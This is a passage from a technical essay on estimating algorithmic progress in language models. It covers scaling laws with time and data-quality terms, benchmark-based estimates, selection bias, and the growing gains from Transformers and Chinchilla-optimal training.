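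Whether such a gain saves compute overall depends on how much people use the model. Suppose the invented model gets its gain of 5 by writing 10,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000. At two operations per parameter per token, each answer takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. To match it, the reference recipe would need another 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP of training and, by the Chinchilla formula, about 209 billion parameters. But each of its 1,000-token answers would take only 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP, so after about 18 billion answers the invented model would have used more compute in total.

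A fair comparison of training methods holds the compute per answer fixed. Where that isn't possible, the extra compute per answer should be reported with the gain, as Davidson and colleagues do. For the small model with a verifier, they report a gain equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute, along with a 200-fold rise in the compute per answer.

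## How fast software progress has been

Software progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance. If that compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could match the performance of the invented model, which used 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 8 × 10^23 after two. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, the two-year figure would be 7.2 × 10^22. Published estimates for language models range from about 3× to about 20× a year, and most have error ranges wider than that spread.

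Nearly all of these estimates are observational. Researchers collect existing models and work out from their compute, performance and release dates how much the methods improved. Some fit a scaling law that includes time. Others pick a level of ability and track how the least training compute used to reach it changes over time.

### A scaling law with a time term

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues. They gathered more than 400 models with test results on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. About 231 had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and dataset size needed for the analysis. The team kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

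They added time to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. A year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters N by e^a and the number of tokens D by e^b. Since compute is about 6ND, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) a year.

In the March 2024 version of the paper, the team's preferred fit showed the compute required for a given level of performance halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Combining the ten best fits gave 7.8 months. The paper rounds these to eight months, or 2.8× a year, which most people quote as 3×. By comparison, Moore's law is a doubling every two years.

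The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models left out of the fit. Versions in which progress changes the exponents α and β predicted almost as well as the preferred one, so we can't tell from the data whether better methods shift the scaling curve sideways or make it steeper.

If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every seven and a half months, it falls by a factor of about 22,000 in nine years, which is the paper's figure for the total gain from 2014 to 2023. The dataset starts in 2012, but the calculation starts in 2014 because that is the first year with a model of known compute. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and the team calls the figure a naive extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues later traced most of a gain of this size to two changes whose benefit grows with scale.

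Even so, compute mattered more. The team estimated each factor's share of the improvement in performance by averaging over the different orders in which the factors could have changed. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, and better methods for 5–40%.

The uncertainty grew in the paper's final NeurIPS version, which gives 6.1 months for the preferred fit and 7.5 months for all the fits combined, the latter with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The abstract rounds this interval to 2 to 22 months, or 64× to 1.5× a year, and labels it a 90% interval. In a later summary for Epoch AI, Ho calls it a 95% interval and says that updated data made it wider. Over nine years, 1.5× a year compounds to about 40× and 64× a year to about 2 × 10^16×, a figure so large that the team's scepticism about the fast end seems reasonable.

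### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Perplexity on Wikipedia says little about how well a modern model writes code or solves maths problems. Benchmarks cover those abilities, but models soon get nearly everything right on them, so a single benchmark rarely covers more than a couple of years. Ho and colleagues built their combined index to get around this. They assume that

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

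where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. Models that took several benchmarks link them together, so two models can be compared without having taken the same tests. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because these link the benchmarks poorly.

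The scale is anchored to WinoGrande, a test of common sense, which is assigned a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts fairly close scores for them on WinoGrande, 83% and 93%, but a wider gap, 40% and 66%, on a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2. The best available models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year.

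Some of that gain came from compute. To find out how much, the researchers looked at three families of Llama models from Meta, each with four models trained by a single recipe. Within these families, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on average. After the researchers subtracted the effect of compute from every model, the remaining ability of frontier models rose by about 0.30 units a year. Gaining 0.30 units from compute alone would take about six times as much compute, so the central estimate of software progress is 6× a year.

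These estimates depend on twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives an estimate of 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×, because ability rose more slowly with compute in Llama 3.1. The researchers don't know why. Across the three families, the 95% intervals run from 1× to 50× a year.

They also tried other methods on the same index:

- Measuring the effect of compute across all models, instead of within families, gives about 3× a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the calculation attributes the combined benefit to compute.
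- An ordinary least-squares regression of ability on compute and release date gives 20×, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×.
- Following the cheapest model at each level of ability gives a median of about 10×, but the results for individual levels range from 2× to 400×.

Their main analysis leaves out models known to be distilled from larger ones. Including them lowers the central estimate only slightly, to about 5×.

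Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of ability. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They combined this trend with a model in which compute for experiments drives the discovery of better methods, and estimated software progress at about 3.5× a year.

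### Following the cheapest model

Aaron Scher of MIRI, a research institute, made the cheapest-model method the main analysis. He used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores he took these steps:

1. Find the first model to reach the score.
2. Find each later model that reached it with less compute than any model before.
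3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date.
4. Read the annual fall in compute from the slope.

The median across the scores is 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the scores Scher trusted most is 57×. After considering other evidence as well, his final estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Two Alibaba models are an example of such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on benchmarks when it reasoned before answering. A tenfold fall in compute over that time is equivalent to about 40× a year. Reasoning doesn't explain all of the fall, because the two base models, before post-training, were also close in ability. But the newer model writes so many more tokens that it costs more to use, despite being smaller.

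Scher measured catch-up progress, so his figures are probably higher than the rate of progress at the frontier. One critic in the comments called the method unreliable but agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up. The critic expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to fall about 13-fold in a year.

### Thin data

Few models have a known compute figure, a comparable score and a place on one of these lines. Scher's line for a score of 45 has six models over seven months and falls by 30,000× a year. It begins with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less compute. That gap reflects how much compute xAI used rather than a week of improvement in the field's methods.

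The index of Ho and colleagues contains an even stranger case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar ability and about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to about 240-million-fold (5^12) in a year.

Removing such models lowers the estimates less than one might expect. After the critic blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B for the high figures, Scher repeated the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The median seems the better summary because a single odd line has little effect on it.

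Errors in the compute estimates also push the result upwards. The method picks the model with the least estimated compute at each score, so it tends to pick models whose estimates are too low. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, largely because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

Missing models can also distort the start of a line. GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models from before 2023, trained with less compute, had no score or no compute estimate. If one of them was actually the first to reach a score of 5, the line for that score should start earlier and probably at a lower level of compute, and the compute needed would fall more slowly.

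### Differences between laboratories

The time-term formula treats all models from the same year as equally well made. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that they are not, and that treating them this way can bias the result in either direction.

If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most compute and data, software progress will look slower than it is. The formula has no term for the quality of a particular laboratory's methods, so some of the benefit of better methods is counted as a benefit of scale. The fit then overstates the effect of scale and leaves too little improvement for the time term.

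The opposite can happen if good methods let a laboratory use less data and compute. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic's methods are good enough to beat xAI with a modest dataset. If Anthropic only wants to be ahead, it has no reason to use a bigger one. The largest runs then belong to laboratories with weaker methods, which makes scale look less useful than it is and software progress look faster than it was. Grok 4 fits this description because it used a great deal of data and compute without a clear lead in ability.

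Whitfill ran a simulation with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated growth rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much laboratories differ in any one year, which Whitfill had to guess.

He also makes a rough comparison that suggests a much larger error. The formula calculates the rate of progress by dividing the time coefficient by the exponent for data, β. Experiments with fixed methods put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 paper's fit puts it at about 0.04. If the fitted β is nine times too small, the growth rate is nine times too high. Progress of 3× a year is e^1.10, a growth rate of 1.10. A ninth of that is 0.12, so progress would be about 1.13× a year.

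That comparison is probably too pessimistic. The 2024 paper generally sets E, the loss that no amount of scale can remove, to zero. Total loss falls by a smaller percentage than the part above E, so a fit without E should give both a smaller β and a smaller time coefficient, and the ratio between them need not change much. When the 2024 team put E back, the halving time stayed about the same. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass.

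Measuring the effect of compute within families of models, as the benchmark index does, avoids much of this problem because the models in a family share a recipe, but it leaves very few models to measure. The least-squares regression on the same index implies that compute helps about a quarter less than the within-family average. The regression's estimate could be lower because the developers using the most compute had somewhat worse methods, but the difference could easily be chance, since the Llama 3.1 family alone gives about the same value as the regression.

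### Training for the benchmarks

Developers have had more chance to tune newer models for popular benchmarks, so benchmarks may overstate how fast models have improved in real use. Older models also look weak on Scher's index because it includes many recent tests of tool use, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023.

Ho and colleagues tested for this by splitting benchmarks by whether a leading laboratory had published a score on them. Models appeared 0.12 units more able on benchmarks with such a score, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences about as large, so this small effect may not be real.

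The result is reassuring about the choice of benchmark, but it can't rule out that all benchmarks overstate progress. Developers may train for benchmark-like tasks in general, which would raise scores in both groups. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast estimates, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

### Post-training and reasoning models

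The time-term fit covers only pretraining and leaves out any improvement from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or reasoning, so it probably underestimates progress in overall ability. Benchmark scores include these improvements, but the compute figures mostly leave out the post-training that produced them. As a result, newer models appear to have used less compute than they did.

For most models in the data, the error is small. Scher thinks post-training usually took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining. Leaving out the invented model's reinforcement learning would overstate a gain by about 11%. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as pretraining for a model like Grok 4, leaving it out would make the gain look twice as large as it was.

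The best measurement of a post-training gain comes from Ho and Arden Berg's Epoch AI study of early reasoning models. They found a roughly tenfold gain on GPQA Diamond and on two sets of maths problems, MATH and a mock version of the AIME competition. If software progresses at 3× a year, a tenfold gain is about two years of progress. For comparison, the final version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the transformer's gain over earlier designs at 9.6×, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 34.5×.

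The tenfold gain isn't an annual rate, however. The benchmarks also suit reasoning unusually well, and part of the gain comes from longer answers. Spread evenly over two years, the gain comes to about 3.2× a year. Multiplying that by the 3× a year for pretraining gives nearly 10× a year. This arithmetic is rough, but it shows how a slow estimate for pretraining can fit with a much faster one for whole models.

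There is no good estimate of how fast post-training improves in general, because developers publish so little about its compute. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of 3× a year but didn't explain it.

### Best guesses

In February 2026 Ho reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI and put overall software progress at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The figure covers all training, including post-training. He considers the evidence poor and relies partly on the fact that different methods all give rates of several times a year. As a simple check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b on MMLU and gets 2× to 5× a year. Eli Lifland estimated about 6.3× a year in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*.

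| Estimate | Measure of ability | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Perplexity | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Benchmark index | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, cheapest model | Benchmark index | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Ho and colleagues, least squares | Benchmark index | 20× | 7× to 40× |
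| MIRI, Scher's overall view | Benchmark average and other evidence | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's overall view | All evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are not equivalent. Some are 95% intervals, those for Scher's and Ho's overall views are 80% intervals, and the one for the cheapest model is just the spread of the results. The rows are also not independent, since most of them use Epoch AI's compute estimates.

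Steven Byrnes's estimate is lower. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than the transformer itself and Chinchilla's correction to model size, add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He has no experience of training language models. He also counts better data separately, so much of his disagreement with the faster estimates is about what to include.

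Byrnes also looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. He attributes roughly 6× of that to cheaper hardware and 2.5× to running the chips more efficiently. The remaining 40× comes from better algorithms and data and works out to only about 1.7× a year. GPT-2 was small, though, and progress may have been faster for larger models.

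Software progress appears to have sped up since the period covered by the 2024 paper. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, with the change coming roughly when reasoning models arrived. Faster growth in compute could also produce such a change, but Ho noted in February 2026 that ability had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Anthropic's account of its 2026 models suggests something similar. A rate near 10× a year is plausible for recent years but much less so over longer periods, because it would mean that methods improved nearly a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3.

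Epoch AI's latest estimate of the annual rate seems to be the one in Ho's review. Epoch's later work on software progress deals with other questions.

### Adding the growth of physical compute

Growth in effective compute is growth in training compute multiplied by software progress. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about 5× a year, but its more recent figures cover chips and spending, and some are lower. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. In November 2026 it put growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. That spending also covers research and serving customers, so neither figure measures the growth of the companies' largest training runs. But if chip supply keeps growing 2.5× a year, training runs can't grow 5× a year for long without using an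 ever larger share of the chips.

The table uses both rates. The last column gives software's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

| Physical compute per year | Software per year | Effective compute per year | Effective compute after three years | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | about 3,400× | 41% |
| 5× | 10× | 50× | 125,000× | 59% |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | about 420× | 55% |
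| 2.5× | 10× | 25× | about 15,600× | 72% |

Suppose the invented model's developer increases its training compute fivefold a year and, after two years, trains a new model with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Relative to the invented model's recipe, the new model's effective compute is 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP if software improves 3× a year and 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP if it improves 10× a year. The second figure is about eleven times the first, although the physical compute is the same in both cases.

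The rate matters just as much for how quickly other developers can catch up. At 3× a year, it would take nearly four years before another developer could match the hypothetical model with less than 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's lower threshold. At 10× a year, it would take less than two years.

Multiplying the growth rate of training compute by the rate of software progress can count the same improvement twice. Byrnes gives the example of a company that buys more chips and sees its utilisation drop from 60% to 40%, because the chips spend more time waiting for each other. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. The company might call that a 1.5× gain from better software, but the extra operations already appear in its training compute. Byrnes suspects that the figure of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes gains of this kind. Estimates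 based on FLOP avoid the problem because they compare operations rather than chips or dollars.

The table also assumes that software would improve at the same rate no matter how fast physical compute grew. If some methods help more at larger scales, part of the measured software progress came from the growth of training runs, and slower growth in compute would slow software progress too.

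## Gains that depend on scale and on the reference

Two of the biggest changes in language modelling seem to have brought larger gains as training runs grew: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and the correction of Kaplan's advice on model size.

### Parallel and diverging curves

For many recipes, the loss above the irreducible level E falls as a power of compute C:

L − E = k × C^(−s)

On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. The constant k sets its height and the exponent s its slope. To find the gain, set the losses of the two recipes equal:

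k_new × C_new^(−s_new) = k_old × C_old^(−s_old)

Solving for C_new and dividing C_old by the result gives

gain = (k_old/k_new)^(1/s_new) × C_old^(1 − s_old/s_new)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent on C_old is zero and the gain is the same multiplier at every level of compute. If the new recipe has the steeper slope, the gain grows as a power of compute.

If the slopes are 0.075 for the old recipe and 0.10 for the new one, the exponent is 1 − 0.075/0.10 = 0.25. The gain then rises tenfold whenever compute rises 10,000-fold.

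| Old recipe's compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2 |
| 10^20 | 20 |
| 10^24 | 200 |

A researcher who tested the new recipe at 10^16 FLOP and assumed parallel lines would estimate that the invented model, trained with 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, has an effective compute of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate from the diverging lines would be 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, more than a thousand times higher.

Tests on small models can also make a useful change look harmful. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. They tested examples of both on small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent changes together gave gains of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and left the larger one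 performing about the same as the baseline.

### Transformers against LSTMs

The main evidence for diverging curves comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had extrapolated. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the level of a weak model with a perplexity of 200. At that loss, the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Published estimates for changes they couldn't test (2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for tokenisers) raised the total gain to about 76×, which is still 290 times smaller than the extrapolated gain.

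They then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. All the models used the same web text and tokeniser, and they searched separately for each design's best learning rate, which sets the size of parameter updates. A "retro" Transformer, with four later improvements undone, represented the 2017 design.

| Recipe | Fitted slope |
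|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

With these slopes, the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The two Transformers' curves are almost parallel. The measured gain over the LSTM reached 29× at a lower target loss, and extrapolating to the compute of 2017's training runs gives about 77×. Sanderson's team estimated 20× to 50× by comparing the compute of the first Transformers with that of earlier translation systems.

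Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 compute budget, Gundlach and colleagues get these gains:

| Change | Gain | Share of total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split of parameters and tokens | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes with a roughly constant gain | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and the paper attributes it to data selection, tokenisers, errors in the slopes or many small innovations.

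The gain from switching to Transformers is about 77× at 2017 compute and 352× at 2023 compute. That is growth of 29% a year, although the switch happened only once. Byrnes makes the same point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and finds it very confusing to call this growth algorithmic progress. Someone who kept training at a fixed small scale would have gained far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP the total gain could be only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from an earlier version of their paper, gives a gain of 21,400× for 2017 to 2025 if compute grows and 155× if it stays at 10^18 FLOP.

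### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% either way, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value. The total gain then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes 22,000×, so there may be no missing 6.5× to explain. The range is also too wide for the paper's total to confirm the earlier estimate. Across the whole range, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total on a log scale.

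In its newsletter, Epoch AI also objects to the long extrapolation. It quotes a gain of over 20,000× and a rate of 2.23× a year, but those figures come from the earlier version of the paper and a larger budget of 10^23 FLOP. The current version gives 2.1× a year.

Poor tuning of the old baseline is harder to rule out, because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that when the slope is 0.05, a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute.

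Research on optimisers shows that poor tuning can create a false gain, or a false trend in a gain as models grow. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many papers had compared their new optimiser with a badly tuned version of AdamW, the standard one. Changing only the learning rate made that baseline up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best new optimisers had a gain of 1.4× on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1× at 1.2 billion. This decline may also be due to tuning, because Qiu and colleagues kept the gain near 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters by adjusting the settings for each size. The gain quickly vanished when they scaled the settings incorrectly.

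The LSTM's shallow slope could have a similar cause. Its settings came mostly from a 2017 study, and during training its error signals travelled back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could use all 128 tokens of each text. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a full search at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. Their Transformer slope agrees with Porian's experiments, but they found very little research on scaling LSTMs to compare their LSTM slope with. However, 128 tokens is very short, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* suggests that longer texts would favour Transformers.

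In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), including LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, trained 380 models of a modern LSTM descendant called xLSTM and 292 dense Transformers, with up to 7 billion parameters and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Across almost five orders of magnitude of compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss than Transformers trained with the same compute. It combines information across tokens with less arithmetic than attention, so the same compute can train a larger model. The growing gap that Gundlach's team measured is therefore due to the LSTM recipe of the 2010s rather than to recurrence itself. That recipe is still the right comparison for a history of progress, since it was the one people had at the time.

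The experiments also don't test changes in data or post-training. Every model was trained on the same web text, so the results can't show whether better data shifts the curve or makes it steeper. Epoch AI points out that scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain why ability recently rose without much growth in training compute.

The experiments support the conclusion that the Transformer's advantage over that LSTM recipe grew severalfold within the range they covered. The size of that advantage at the frontier is uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction, even if the curves stay straight.

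### From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's

The gain from correcting Kaplan's 2020 advice on model size can be estimated from the Chinchilla formula without new training runs. Gundlach and colleagues assume the formula is correct and calculate how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's advice. Under Kaplan's rule, parameters grow with compute C as C^0.73, while tokens D grow only as C^0.27. The data term in the formula, B/D^0.28, therefore falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or C^−0.076. With the best split, the whole reducible loss falls as C^−0.154, about twice as steeply. At large scale the data term dominates the reducible loss under Kaplan's rule, so the gain from switching to the best split grows roughly as the square root of compute.

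The paper's formula gives the following results.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Tokens under Kaplan's rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.27 billion | 6.2 billion | 1.0× |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7× |
| 7.2 × 10^24 | 5.0 trillion | 237 billion | 40× |

The last row is the invented model's budget. For that budget, Kaplan's rule gives a model 50 times larger, trained on a fiftieth of the data. At 10^19 FLOP the two rules agree almost exactly, so a comparison at that scale would have shown no gain.

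Developers never followed the rule that far. At GPT-3's compute, the rule calls for about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and the gain from switching would be 11×. GPT-3 actually had about a third as many parameters and three times as many tokens, for which the Chinchilla formula gives a gain of only about 3×. For the largest PaLM model, the gain is about 26× under the rule and 3.6× for the split it actually used. *Algorithmic progress in language models* calculated gains of 1.75× at GPT-2's scale and 4× at PaLM's, which fits the smaller figures. The gain does grow with scale, but a history of progress should measure it from the splits developers actually used rather than from the rule.

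### Why gains don't simply multiply

Forecasters often multiply gains, so that a 2× change and a 3× change make 6×. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with the four improvements that separate their two Transformers. Measured by undoing one improvement at a time, the gains ranged from under 1.05× for the learning-rate schedule to 1.87× for normalising the inputs of each block of the network instead of its outputs. Multiplying the four gains predicts 3.55×, but the measured gain from all four together was 1.33×. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying predicts 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

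Their explanation is that the parts of a recipe suit each other. They compare it to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Likewise, removing one improvement from a modern recipe may hurt performance more than adding it helped when it was new.

The size of the effect depends on how the gains are measured, though. The gains for single changes come from individual training runs, while the combined gains of 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted across many sizes. A footnote gives the combined gains from individual runs as 2.7× for the four improvements and 5.9× for the whole step. Dividing 5.9 by 2.7 leaves 2.2× for the switch from the LSTM to the retro Transformer, and multiplying that by 3.55 predicts about 7.8× for the whole step. When all the gains come from individual runs, multiplying therefore overstates the whole step by about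 a third, rather than by the factor of 2.7 obtained from the headline figures. Because multiplying still overstates the gain, a total built from separately published gains, like the 76× above, is probably somewhat too high.

### Choosing the reference

When curves diverge, even the rate of progress depends on the reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. They assume that the gain over dense Transformers stays at 2×, but the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The starting gain of 100× in the table is made up.

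| Year | Gain over LSTMs | Gain over dense Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100× | 2× |
| 1 | 163× | 2× |
| 2 | 266× | 2× |
| 3 | 433× | 2× |

Both columns are correct, and nobody invents a new method during these years. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows about eightfold a year measured against LSTMs and fivefold measured against dense Transformers. Fast algorithmic progress relative to an old recipe therefore doesn't guarantee any relative to current models.

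The growth in the LSTM column also depends on how fast compute grows. A gain that rises as C^0.28 grows about 57% a year when compute grows 5× a year, and about 29% a year when compute grows 2.5×.

The 0% in the example may not be realistic, because the gain from mixture-of-experts may grow with scale. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the gain over dense models rises as a power of compute, to over 7× at 10^22 FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. As a test, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence of a gain well above 2×, but a single pair of models can't show how the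 gain changes with scale. Forethought cites another study that found a gain of 20× at 10^20 FLOP.

A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), finds that these models have the same exponents as dense models when size is measured by active parameters, and that extra experts mainly change the constants. If that holds in practice, the gain measured against the dense reference would grow little or not at all, as in the example. If Tian's team is right, it would grow somewhat. Either way, the LSTM and dense columns would match only if LSTMs and dense Transformers had the same slope, which they don't in these experiments.

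## Data quality as a term in the scaling law

The Chinchilla formula counts every training token equally, regardless of quality. The simplest way to include data quality is a factor q, the number of tokens from a reference dataset that one token of a new dataset is worth. This factor acts as a compute multiplier, so if each token is worth two reference tokens, the effect is the same as doubling the compute. This holds only under conditions that developers often can't meet, mainly because the best text is scarce and they have to repeat it.

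### What quality can mean

Researchers use "quality" to mean how clean the data is, how varied it is, how difficult it is, or how close it is to the tasks the model will face. Clean data contains little spam or garbled text, and varied data covers many subjects and styles. These properties can conflict. For example, a collection of school maths problems may be clean and close to a maths test but have almost no variety.

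The best difficulty for training examples can depend on the compute budget. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes experiments in which easier examples helped more on a small budget, and harder or more diverse ones helped more on a large budget.

Many developers score documents with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise text that resembles a set of good examples. The score depends heavily on who picked the examples.

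### Why loss can't rank datasets

Training one model on each dataset and comparing their losses on held-out text of the same kind as their training data is not a fair test of data quality, because the models are tested on different text. Computer code is more predictable than prose, so a model trained on code can have a lower loss without being more capable. A dataset that repeated one sentence a billion times would bring the loss close to zero.

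Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* when they compared filtered text, repeated text and text mixed with code. For that comparison, they scored the models on 19 language tasks instead of using loss.

Testing every dataset on the same text solves only part of the problem, because that text favours the datasets that resemble it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) averages the loss over three test collections, and cites evidence that filtering with a classifier can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on text considered high-quality. So q, like any compute-equivalent gain, depends on the test as well as the reference.

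### Why q multiplies compute

If each token is worth q reference tokens, qD replaces D in the formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β, with 6ND = C

With D′ = qD, the loss becomes E + A/N^α + B/D′^β, and multiplying both sides of the budget 6ND = C by q gives 6ND′ = qC. This is the original problem with a budget of qC. The lowest loss achievable with the better data and compute C is therefore the same as with the reference data and compute qC, so q is the compute-equivalent gain.

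To get the full gain from better data, the developer has to train a larger model on fewer tokens, because less of the remaining loss comes from a shortage of data. The best N grows as q^0.45, and the number of training tokens shrinks by the same factor. For the invented model's budget, q = 2 moves the best split from 101 billion parameters and 11.9 trillion tokens to 138 billion parameters and 8.7 trillion tokens.

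The table shows what happens if the developer keeps the invented model at 100 billion parameters.

| q | Gain if N is chosen again | Gain if N stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 27 |

Modest improvements lose almost nothing, but even perfect data could not give this model a gain above about 174, because the loss from having too few parameters remains.

The derivation also assumes that the developer has enough fresh, higher-quality text (8.7 trillion tokens in the example with q = 2) and that better data changes nothing else in the formula, including the exponents and the floor E.

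### A scaling law with a quality term

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality measure Q to the formula:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Q is 1 for clean data and lower for worse data, and γ determines how strongly the loss depends on Q. Q has two proposed definitions. The simpler is the share of the data that is not corrupted. The other is e^(−Δ), where the deficiency Δ can combine noise, lack of coverage, repetition and synthetic text. The paper's experiments test only corruption.

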